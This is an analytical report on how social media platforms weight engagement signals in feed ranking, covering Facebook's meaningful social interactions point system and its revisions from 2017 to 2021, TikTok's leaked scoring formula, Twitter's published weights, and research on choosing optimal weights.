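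The evidence most likely determined that comments should count for more than likes and friends for more than strangers, but it is much less clear that it determined how much more. The five points for a reaction match the weight Facebook was already using in 2017, so the team may simply have kept it. The published accounts do not explain why a significant comment needed five tokens instead of three or ten, or compare 30 points with 20 or 40. Metz concludes that the process had "the sheen of statistical rigor" but also involved trial and error and human judgment, and the round numbers are consistent with that.

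Facebook told Metz that a significant amount of internal and external research led to MSI, and that before launch it ran three tests on a subset of users, applying the point scale at various strengths. Such tests can show how strongly to apply a set of points. But if each test scaled all the points together, none of them tried a ratio other than 30 to 1.

Two outside researchers told Metz the work was too narrow. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of their posts or the comments on them. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said such a change would need thousands of different tests. He also pointed out that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network, and a survey of five large markets could easily miss a difference like that.

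Facebook told investors on an earnings call around the start of February 2018 that it would use surveys to find out what "meaningful" meant, according to The Star's *Facebook is counting on user surveys for a meaningful feed* (2018). By then the team had already surveyed 69,000 people and set the weights for the first half of the year.

### Who made the change, and why

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri announced the change on 11 January 2018. Zuckerberg said he was changing the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. According to the December note, "News Feed", meaning the team under Mosseri, chose the goal. This team probably proposed the measure and Zuckerberg probably approved its direction, but neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz say who proposed or approved the 30 points.

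Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and show those posts higher, but he gave no weights. Publishers and businesses would lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts. Mosseri gave live video as an example of what would do well, since it drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video. He also promised that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

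Facebook said it made the change to improve people's well-being. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had argued that health and happiness depend heavily on close relationships. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, notably of video, was worse for people than interacting with others, and he presented the change as a sacrifice because it would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Mosseri told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing interactions.

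The company also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz report it from training videos and memos. In one video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Staff could sincerely hold both views, and the documents can't show which mattered more to Zuckerberg.

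The relationship multipliers have two plausible explanations. Narayanan argues that a system built only for engagement would learn by itself whose posts each user responds to. He therefore sees the multipliers as a deliberate preference for friends and family that reduced engagement somewhat in the short term. But Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had found people posted more when their friends interacted with them, so the multipliers could also have increased engagement over time.

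The leaked documents need to be read with care. A former employee who had worked on platform safety told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of them are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal network, and that reporters should give more of their organisational context. The December note is strong evidence of the weights because it sets out the final scale and explains the method, while a remark in a comment thread shows only one employee's view. The published record is also incomplete. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that Gizmodo published three parts of an internal series revisiting the metric but held back two as too sensitive.

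### One measure for ranking and for success

Facebook used the points both to rank posts in the feed and to measure whether the feed was improving. Hagey and Horwitz describe the table as a system the company used to measure its success, and the December note describes News Feed's decision "to goal on" meaningful interactions. A later internal Facebook post about a ranking experiment lists MSI and sessions among the "core growth metrics" for judging the result.

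Using one measure for both purposes hides mistakes in the weights. For example, a friendly post might get 40 likes and two significant comments, while a quarrel might get 10 likes and six significant comments, all from friends.

| Points for a significant comment | Friendly post | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 190 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |

Suppose that five points per comment would reflect what users value, but Facebook sets the weight at 30 and the feed favours quarrels as a result. An A/B test will still show that the new feed produces more MSI points per user, because the test also counts each comment at 30. The change will look like a success, and a team with an MSI target will have met it.

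The test can still reveal bad predictions because it counts the comments people actually wrote. If the model predicts six comments and the post gets only one, the post earns fewer points than predicted. But no result measured in MSI can show that 30 was the wrong weight. That requires a different measure, such as a survey asking people whether they were glad to have seen the post.

Facebook also tracked daily users, sessions, revenue and time spent, which would have shown if a change raised meaningful social interactions (MSI) while driving people away. In written answers to US senators, Facebook (2021) said that its evaluation of employees "does not turn on any single goal or metric" and that their goals included safety and the prevalence of objectionable content. It added that it would not count a change as a success if the change raised problematic content along with engagement.

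The new system did well on those commercial measures in 2018. Tests that August showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz say time spent on Facebook declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 note in which time spent looking at News Feed rose. Daily users and revenue are poor checks on whether an interaction was meaningful, because a heated argument can also bring people back. User surveys were a better check, and by the summer of 2018 many of the people Facebook surveyed felt that their feeds had got worse.

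## Side effects and revisions inside Facebook, 2018 to 2021

The 2018 user surveys asked about the whole feed, so they couldn't show which weight was at fault, and Facebook took two more years to correct even a simple one. The preference for friends did some good, since Hagey and Horwitz report that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful. But the points for actions such as comments and reshares caused most of the harm, and they outweighed that benefit.

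### Warnings from staff, publishers and parties

The earliest warning about side effects came in 2017, before there was any data. Facebook staff were discussing whether giving an emoji reaction five points would favour controversial posts, and one of them wrote that it could also let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Merrill and Oremus. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Facebook could have checked with an A/B test comparing a reaction weight of one with a weight of five.

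In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive articles were spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

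This could happen because the point table gave a comment attacking an article as many points as one praising it. A significant comment between strangers was worth 9 points, so 16,000 of them would have earned 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends.

Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own research supported part of his complaint. Metz describes a November 2018 memo which found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The memo's author also looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a provocative article may attract both clicks and angry comments. Even so, a publisher who noticed the pattern would have a reason to publish provocative articles. The memo's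 author compared such material to fast food, which sells well until customers connect it with obesity, and wrote that the financial incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

Lars Backstrom, by then a Facebook vice president of engineering, answered that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to track those down. (The integrity team works on the quality and trustworthiness of what people post.)

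European political parties made a similar complaint about the 2018 change, which Facebook researchers reported in a note of 1 April 2019. The parties said Facebook's heavy emphasis on reshares rewarded provocative posts, while engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

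These are politicians' accounts of their own behaviour, and they have an incentive to blame an algorithm. The Washington Post (2021) had the analytics firm Sotrender check the Polish complaint against posts on the parties' official pages. Before 2018 a mix of positive and negative posts seemed to do well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. Changes in what the parties posted matched the complaint less closely. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place. The evidence that the feed rewarded negative posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made parties negative.

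American data has a similar gap. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a 2022 study of posts by local parties. The researchers thought Facebook's changes might have doubled the shares of local Republican posts compared with Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. But the shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after the new formula launched, and they said the cause was difficult to know.

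Facebook replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, which she said it was not. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook is the chief cause, but the parties had made the narrower complaint that attacks got them more reach than policy did. This could be true even if Facebook played a small part in polarisation overall.

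### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

Facebook revised the weight of the angry reaction three times.

| Date | Value in likes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | An emoji takes more effort than a like, and Facebook wanted more interaction |
| 2018 | 4 | No reason reported; the cut applied to every emoji reaction |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | Users disliked getting angry reactions; again the cut applied to every reaction |
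| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | Angry reactions were common on harmful posts, and staff wanted a value they could defend publicly |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation and toxicity, health misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. These findings suggested that giving all five emotion reactions the same weight was a mistake.

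An angry face is also a poor measure of what a reader wants more of. Mark Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, even though the formula would then show that user more posts of the same kind. Milli and colleagues' rule bases a signal's weight on how well it reflects what users value, so it would give the angry face very little weight, or perhaps a negative one.

In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. It is unclear where the company used this or what it achieved. In July staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four times the value of a like because they were safer. Supporters argued that the proposal would be an easy fix and would raise fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. But it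 depended on senior staff being comfortable with "the principle of different values for different reaction types". At the last minute somebody stopped the plan to extend the measures worldwide. "The voice of caution won out," a staff member wrote afterwards. Later that year staff again proposed a lower value for anger, and one suggested removing the button, but the weights did not change.

Staff on the cautious side pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A 2021 study found that extreme parties drew more anger and more love. In a separate discussion of that study, one employee was uncomfortable treating some legal parties as less worthy of distribution than others. A colleague replied that Facebook could still ask what kinds of messages its choices were amplifying without singling out parties.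 The colleague's position seems stronger, because giving every emotion four points is also a choice about what to amplify, though equal weights were easier to defend to a politician who complained.

Research eventually changed minds by showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook had chosen its weights partly to encourage people to post, so this was a problem even by its own standard. It cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and then staff drafted separate values for the second half of 2020. Metz quotes from the draft of 31 July, for which staff had talked to the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable" for anger. The research had supported a low weight, and staff chose 0 over 0.5 partly on public relations grounds.

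After the cut to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off.

Angry reactions were rare, which makes the lack of any effect on activity less surprising. At 1.5 points each, they added about 0.64 billion points a week, around 1% of what likes added, so removing them could barely affect the average post.

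The improvement is harder to attribute to the cut in the angry reaction's weight alone, because in the same revision Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each and stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, a comment consisting of a full stop had been worth 15 likes, which anyone doing the indifference check would probably have questioned. The extra half point for "love" alone added 5.5 billion points a week, more than eight times what the cut to "angry" removed. Unless the data scientists tested the angry weight separately, they measured the combined effect of all these changes. The size of the improvement is also unreported.

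When asked about the angry reaction in 2021, Lever said Facebook tries to understand what gives people negative experiences and to show less of it, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. The history of the weight mostly supports him on intent, but Facebook kept the weight at four likes after its own researchers had linked the reaction to harmful posts. A year after the cut, Poland's far-right Confederation party, whose posts relied on emotional messages, told the Post it hadn't noticed much difference.

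### Points for what other people will do

A harder dispute concerned reshares. Facebook's formula rewarded a post for the interactions it expected from the viewer, and also for the interactions it expected from other people if the viewer passed the post on. Staff called the second part "downstream MSI". A researcher who was leaving the company wrote out the formula in a note of December 2020, which survives in the same file as Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*:

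V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

Upstream stands for the viewer's own predicted interactions, and downstream for predicted interactions further along the chain. γ₂ sets how much downstream interactions count relative to upstream ones, and γ₁ multiplies the whole score. An ordinary penalty for a harmful post lowers γ₁, while removing downstream prediction sets γ₂ to zero.

Suppose two posts could go at the top of a woman's feed. One is her cousin's photograph, which she'll probably like and nobody will share. The other is an accusation against a politician, which interests her less but will start an argument among her friends if she shares it.

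| Post | Upstream | Downstream | Score with γ₂ = 1 | Score with γ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's photograph | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Accusation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

With γ₂ at 1, she sees the accusation first because of how other people are likely to respond to it, even though her own preferences would not put it first. This helped divisive posts, which tend to produce long comment threads wherever they appear, because each comment counted for far more than a like. Facebook's researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Reshares can spread a post well beyond the people who know its author, so they weakened the preference for friends that had been the best part of the 2018 change.

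In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others then reduced the downstream term for posts about politics and health in early tests, and less false content spread. Facebook made this change for both subjects in the spring of 2020. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a launch announcement titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health".

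That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change to other subjects. Her account of the meeting is the main evidence of his view. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues. She said he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is a colleague's summary, and Zuckerberg may have meant only that a large loss would be unacceptable. Even so, the condition was strange for this fix, because MSI counted comments and reshares and the downstream term was meant to increase both. Removing the term would almost certainly lower MSI, whether or not the lost comments were valuable.

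In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that a user would comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. User surveys were another reason for the company to show less politics. Facebook later reduced political content worldwide, then reversed that policy in January 2025.

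The departing researcher thought that penalising downstream interactions was the wrong remedy. A team that wants high engagement and little misinformation, the researcher argued, should demote posts according to their probability of being misinformation. A downstream penalty also demotes harmless posts, such as an appeal to find a missing dog, so for any given level of engagement users would see more misinformation than under a direct penalty. Downstream predictions should also fall on their own when a post is likely to be false, since the model learns that Facebook will demote it in friends' feeds too. And because Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, including downstream engagement, teams would have a reason to find new signals that promoted the same posts again.

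The first two objections depend on Facebook being able to recognise misinformation, and in much of the world it often couldn't. An internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, gives this as the reason for wanting to remove downstream share predictions from all content in countries at risk of violence. The classifier that identified political posts missed too many of them there, so a change limited to political posts would miss them as well. The team planned a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would compare three measures, each applied to 1% of users, with a control group of the same size:

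- slowing down posts that move quickly from one reshare to the next
- demoting posts that are two or more reshares away from the original
- removing the downstream share prediction for every post

None of these three measures requires software to judge what a post says. Staff thought they could also defend a general rule about virality in public more easily than a decision about one post. A team member wrote that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. But the team intended all three for crises. The researcher's third objection also applies to them, and the remedy would be to change the success metric along with the formula.

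### Live video and scores with no ceiling

Facebook also wanted people to stream live video, and its formula already rewarded the many interactions that live video drew. Facebook gave live video an additional weight of up to 600 times, according to Merrill and Oremus. According to one internal document, the weight was partly to blame for "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos".

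Live video played a large part in the racial justice protests of 2020 and in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Immediately after the attack, Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60 as one of its emergency measures. Even 60 was ten times the sixfold difference in interactions that Mosseri had described. Facebook did not answer the Post's questions about the weight, but in a 2021 memo it defended lifting its emergency measures, including a separate limit on live videos that its systems flagged as possibly about the election. It called that limit a "crude, catch-all measure" that had also affected a lot of normal content, and said it withdrew such measures as conditions became more normal, in some cases after February. That is a fair argument against keeping a blunt limit, but it doesn't explain why live video needed a weight of 600 in ordinary times.

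In 2019, a data scientist discovered a second problem caused by large multipliers. The average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a post it considered harmful by multiplying its score by a fraction. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the reduction at between 50% and 90%, so a post that scored a billion would still have at least 100 million after the penalty.

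| Score before the penalty | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 40 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

If competing posts score about 300, either cut moves the first post well down the feed but has no visible effect on the second. Facebook would have to halve a score of a billion about 22 times to bring it down to 300. So the penalties had the least effect on the posts that the formula scored highest, which were also the most likely to reach a large audience. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

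The safety measures did some good overall. When Facebook experimentally switched some of them off for a group of users, those users saw more misinformation and more low-quality and shocking posts. But an average like that can hide a complete failure on a handful of posts. Engineers could have prevented the failure by capping scores, or by keeping harmful posts out of the top positions whatever their scores. They could have found it sooner by checking how many views each penalised post lost.

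### Who could stop a fix

Data scientists and researchers often proposed new weights, but they needed the agreement of people with other responsibilities to launch one. According to *Political Influences on Content Policy*, which the departing researcher also wrote, significant News Feed launches went through a review that included the public policy department, which dealt with governments. The researcher wrote that this department commonly blocked launches that would hurt politically sensitive people or publishers. In July 2020, for example, reviewers vetoed changes to group recommendations because certain producers would notice a drop in distribution and might accuse Facebook of bias during the US election.

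In June 2018 senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about the feed. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said the word "healthy" was cover for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. Meanwhile, European parties were complaining that Facebook rewarded extremists. Any new weight on political posts would help some politicians and hurt others, so the people who handled Facebook's relations with politicians had an interest in every decision.

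Staff disagreed about whether this was improper. Defenders usually argued that public policy staff understood local politics and legal risks. The researcher answered that an independent team could supply the same knowledge, and proposed keeping the public policy and communications teams out of content decisions. One colleague objected that Facebook was already removing too much speech. Another largely agreed with the memo but feared that following it could get the company banned, taxed or broken up.

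Zuckerberg ranked above the reviewers, and he had reasons to hesitate besides protecting engagement. TIME describes a proposal to act against pages that relied on "manufactured virality", or reposting other people's material. These pages produced nearly two thirds of the misinformation from pages but less than a fifth of page views. The employees expected no loss of daily visits or likes, and no harm to free speech, since they would demote only unoriginal reposts. Zuckerberg still appeared to discourage further research. The case fits Facebook's statement to US senators that it doesn't judge employees by any single metric, but it does little to suggest that misinformation was one of the metrics that could block a change.

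The time from first warning to correction varied a great deal.

| Problem | First warning or finding | Correction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI was reducing daily users on Android phones in India | April 2018 | A different balance of MSI and video in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 | 5 months |
| Angry reactions favoured harmful posts | Staff question in 2017, evidence in 2019 | Weight of zero around 1 October 2020 | About 3 years from the question |
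| Reshares spread false and divisive posts | Proposal of April 2019 | Politics and health in spring 2020, wider tests on politics in August 2021 | 1 year for the first step, 28 months for the second |

The Indian case, which Metz reports from a 2019 research note, shows how fast Facebook could move. When MSI began to make it lose daily users, the company relied less on the metric and recommended more videos. It didn't have to settle whether the old weights had been wrong in principle, because managers already tracked daily users and the number was falling. There was no comparable metric for misinformation and anger in 2018, so people who wanted to reduce them first had to gather evidence of the problem and then show that a fix would have little downside.

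By early 2019 the ranking team had also concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. According to Stepanov, in April 2020 a fix for misinformation still could not launch if it materially reduced MSI.

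## What leaks, code and insiders disclosed, 2021 to 2024

In December 2021, soon after the Facebook documents became public, the New York Times published details of an internal document that explained TikTok's recommendation system to the company's staff. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, listed the algorithm's four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". TikTok ranked videos by a score with four terms:

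score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the symbols, as *What Makes TikTok Tick* points out. P is most likely the predicted chance of an action, E an expected amount, and V the value TikTok puts on each, which makes V a weight. Playtime probably means how long the viewer will watch. Gizmodo Australia took it to mean the length of the video, but TikTok already knows that length and wouldn't need to estimate it.

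The published accounts give no numbers for V, and without them nobody can use the formula to rank two videos. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a like and an expected playtime of 12 seconds, while another has a 3% chance and 40 seconds, and they are equal on comments and plays. The second video's expected playtime is 28 seconds longer, but its chance of a like is 7 percentage points lower, so it ranks higher only if a like is worth less than 400 seconds of playtime.

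The goals are also hard to find in the formula, since no term measures what a creator gains or whether the viewer will still be using the app next year. TikTok has said publicly that it weights behaviours "based on their value to a user", a phrase Milli and colleagues quote. But "platform value" is among the internal goals, so that claim can't be confirmed without the missing numbers. According to We Got This Covered, TikTok's staff also described the equation as "highly simplified" and said the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

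Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, found little in it about how TikTok makes its predictions. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him calling the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" and crediting TikTok's success to its huge volume of data and highly engaged users.

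### Twitter's table of weights

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought five months earlier and later renamed X, published much of the code behind its For You feed. In its announcement, Twitter described a neural network with about 48 million parameters that scored roughly 1,500 posts per visit, predicting ten kinds of engagement for each. The announcement did not include the weights given to these predictions. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed them in a text file that accompanied the machine learning code.

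In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. He also pointed out that the formula wasn't in the code. Companies adjust their weights often and store them separately, so they can release all their ranking code without revealing any weights.

Twitter changed the table within days. Brigadir and Boykis (2023), in *Awesome Twitter Algo*, an annotated guide to the release, preserved the first version.

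| Predicted action | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | 12 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 (shared) | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 11 (shared) | 10 |
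| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −369 |

The revision cut the weight of a reply from 54 times that of a like to 27 times. It also separated the two ways of opening a conversation. In the first version, the system multiplied the probability of the more likely one by 11. If it now adds both, a viewer who is certain to do both contributes 21 points instead of 11, which would offset some of the cut to replies.

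Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* offers one explanation for the change. It reports that Twitter's engineers called the earlier weights a legacy of the period when Jack Dorsey ran the company. The article warrants some caution because it says the old weights favoured likes over reposts, while the first table favoured reposts over likes.

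The two versions still cause confusion. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites Messing as reporting that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Messing had written that a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, which made it worth 54 likes. The ratio of 27 likes to a reply comes from the revised table. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses the revised values to model how posts spread, with an assumed weight of 2 for quote posts, which have no weight in Twitter's table. X published a new set of weights in 2026.

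*Engagement Weight Calculator* mistakenly reads the table as meaning that a post needs 738 likes to offset one report. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the likes and reports a post has already received. An extra 0.1 percentage points in the viewer's chance of reporting a post cancels an extra 73.8 points in the chance of liking it. Such a large weight on reports requires very accurate predictions. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points, the post's score falls as much as it would if the chance of a like dropped by 7.4 points.

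The code applied other multipliers after computing the weighted sum. Brigadir and Boykis found that it multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer didn't follow the author. To keep one author from filling the feed, it also reduced an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%. Posts by subscribers to Twitter Blue, the company's paid service, had their scores multiplied by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. For a follower, a subscriber's third post therefore had 1.75 times its original score, which was higher than the score of a non-subscriber's first post with the same weighted sum.

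Narayanan warns that multiplying a post's score by 4 does not multiply its audience by 4. Reach depends on the competing posts and on how users respond, so only Twitter could measure the effect, with an A/B test. Bekavac and Mayer found that by the 2025 version of the code, X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer runs, though the post author's verification status was still an input to the ranking model. That version also set all 30 engagement weights to a default of zero and left out the values X used in practice.

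The 2023 release didn't reveal the success metric either. Twitter said publicly that it was optimising "unregretted user minutes", but Brigadir and Boykis could not find out how it measured them. The code did show that Twitter counted how often it displayed posts by Musk, by prominent Democrats and by prominent Republicans, and sent the counts to its A/B testing platform. Messing notes that Twitter had historically used this platform to decide whether to launch a change. A new weight that reduced Musk's reach could therefore have been harder to launch, even though Musk's name had no weight in the formula. Brigadir and Boykis interpret the counting as monitoring, with no direct effect on recommendations. Two hours after publishing the code, Twitter deleted the part that singled out Musk's account.

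### Equal shares of the score

Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each action added "a near-equal amount to the score" and later tuned them to platform metrics. This explanation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, comes from the same file as the table. Twitter probably added the explanation when it revised the table, because Brigadir and Boykis, who worked from the first version, wrote that the release did not describe how the company chose the weights.

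Because this method makes each weight inversely proportional to the action's average probability, the weights can also be used to calculate the ratios between those probabilities. If nobody had adjusted the revised weights, they would imply that the model predicted 27 likes for every reply, 150 for every reply that the author engages with and 738 for every report. Comparing these ratios with the real averages would show how far later tuning had moved each weight from its original value. Twitter did not publish the averages, so outsiders can't tell which weights come from the original rule and which from years of experiments.

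Equal contribution is a reasonable starting point because it stops the most common action from dominating the score. But it is a convention for putting signals on the same scale, and does not reflect what each action is worth. It would give a high weight to any rare action, including one that people mostly perform by accident. It also does not determine whether a weight should be positive or negative, so somebody had to decide separately that a report counts against a post.

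The result also depends on how engineers divide up the actions. In the revised table, four of the eight positive actions are replying, writing a reply that the post's author engages with, and two ways of opening a conversation. If every action contributed equally, half of the positive score would come from conversation. If the engineers had combined those four into one action, conversation would have contributed a fifth. Changes to the app can also alter the weights under this rule. A redesigned button that doubled the number of replies would halve the weight of a reply, even if people valued replies as much as before.

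### A theory of the best weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg's rule for the best weights, value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction error, comes from their model of one user and two competing producers. The model also covers how easily producers can manipulate each action. One producer's item is worth more to the user than the other's, and the system's prediction for each action on each item is a sum of four parts:

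prediction = value + bias + error + effort

Value is what the item is worth to the user on reflection. Bias covers other reasons for taking that action on that item, such as a headline that attracts clicks. Error is random and comes from training the model on limited data. Effort is what the producer does to attract the action without improving the item.

The value-faithfulness of an action is the average gap between its predictions for the better item and the worse one, before any effort by producers. The user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first. That probability depends on the weighted gap between the items divided by the size of the combined error, and the rule gives the weights that maximize this ratio.

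In one of the paper's simulations, for example, the better item has a value of 1 and the worse one 0. A bias of 0.75 on the better item gives both actions a value-faithfulness of 1.75. The error variance is 1 for the first action and 3 for the second, so the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Weight on the accurate signal | Weight on the noisy signal | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|---|
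| 0.75 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 89% |

Giving the noisy signal an equal weight is as bad as ignoring it.

This rule can give very different weights from Twitter's original method. Suppose people like 3% of the posts they value and 1% of the others, and reply to 0.06% and 0.02%. Both actions are three times as likely on a valued post, but replies are 50 times rarer, so the difference in probability between valued and other posts is 50 times smaller for replies. If the model estimates each probability as a simple frequency from the same number of views, the error variance is roughly proportional to the frequency, so it is also about 50 times smaller. These cancel, so a reply should get about the same weight as a like. The equal-contribution method would give it 50 times the weight. Real models have more complicated errors, but the example shows that rarity alone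 doesn't justify a large weight.

### What producers do in response

Producers in the model can spend effort on attracting likes, clicks or any other action. They put more effort into actions that have a high weight and are easy to manipulate. Each action is equally hard for both producers to manipulate, so at equilibrium they make the same effort, which cancels out in the ranking. The best weights for the user are therefore the same whether or not producers try to manipulate the system.

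The producers still lose from this, because each has to spend effort just to keep up with the other. The best weights for producers place more emphasis on actions that are difficult to manipulate, so a company that cares about its producers may choose somewhat different weights from one that considers only its users.

The result for users depends on assumptions that real feeds often violate. A page that copies viral posts and a newspaper with an editorial code don't find it equally easy to provoke angry comments. If manipulation is easier for the producer of the worse item, the producers' efforts no longer cancel out, and that item can rank above the better one. The model also fixes each item's value in advance, so it can't show producers making worse items, which BuzzFeed and the European parties said Facebook's weights had pushed them to do. Milli and colleagues note that the result would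 change if effort improved the items.

They also tested the rule on data from a collection of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they calculated weights for six reactions and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the value-faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They compared their weights with weights that ignored prediction error, and with Facebook's rule of one point for a like and five for any other reaction.

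Their weights gave the most user value of the three. The top links also included less misinformation and came from higher-quality websites, although the method didn't aim at either. This is encouraging, but nobody saw a feed ranked with these weights. The standard of value is also questionable, because people may love a false story. The best weights favoured "love" and "wow", which fits poorly with the finding by Facebook's data scientists that "wow" was more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Perhaps the improvement came mostly from giving less weight to anger, which Facebook's rule counted as highly as love.

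### What seven platforms had learned

Milli and colleagues judge weights by whether people see what they value. Companies more often judge them by whether people come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where some of their staff discussed this. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours discussing 20 propositions about ranking, and the paper gives the public evidence for each.

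The discussion was off the record. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers, said such a meeting was necessary because companies treat their findings as trade secrets and academics can't run the experiments themselves (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

The most important finding for anyone choosing weights was about how platforms use quality signals. These signals score an item the same way for every user, such as by the chance that it is spam or clickbait, or by how informative it is. Most of the platforms gave them substantial weight, which reduces engagement somewhat at first. Participants generally believed that many such signals significantly increase how many people keep using the platform in the long run.

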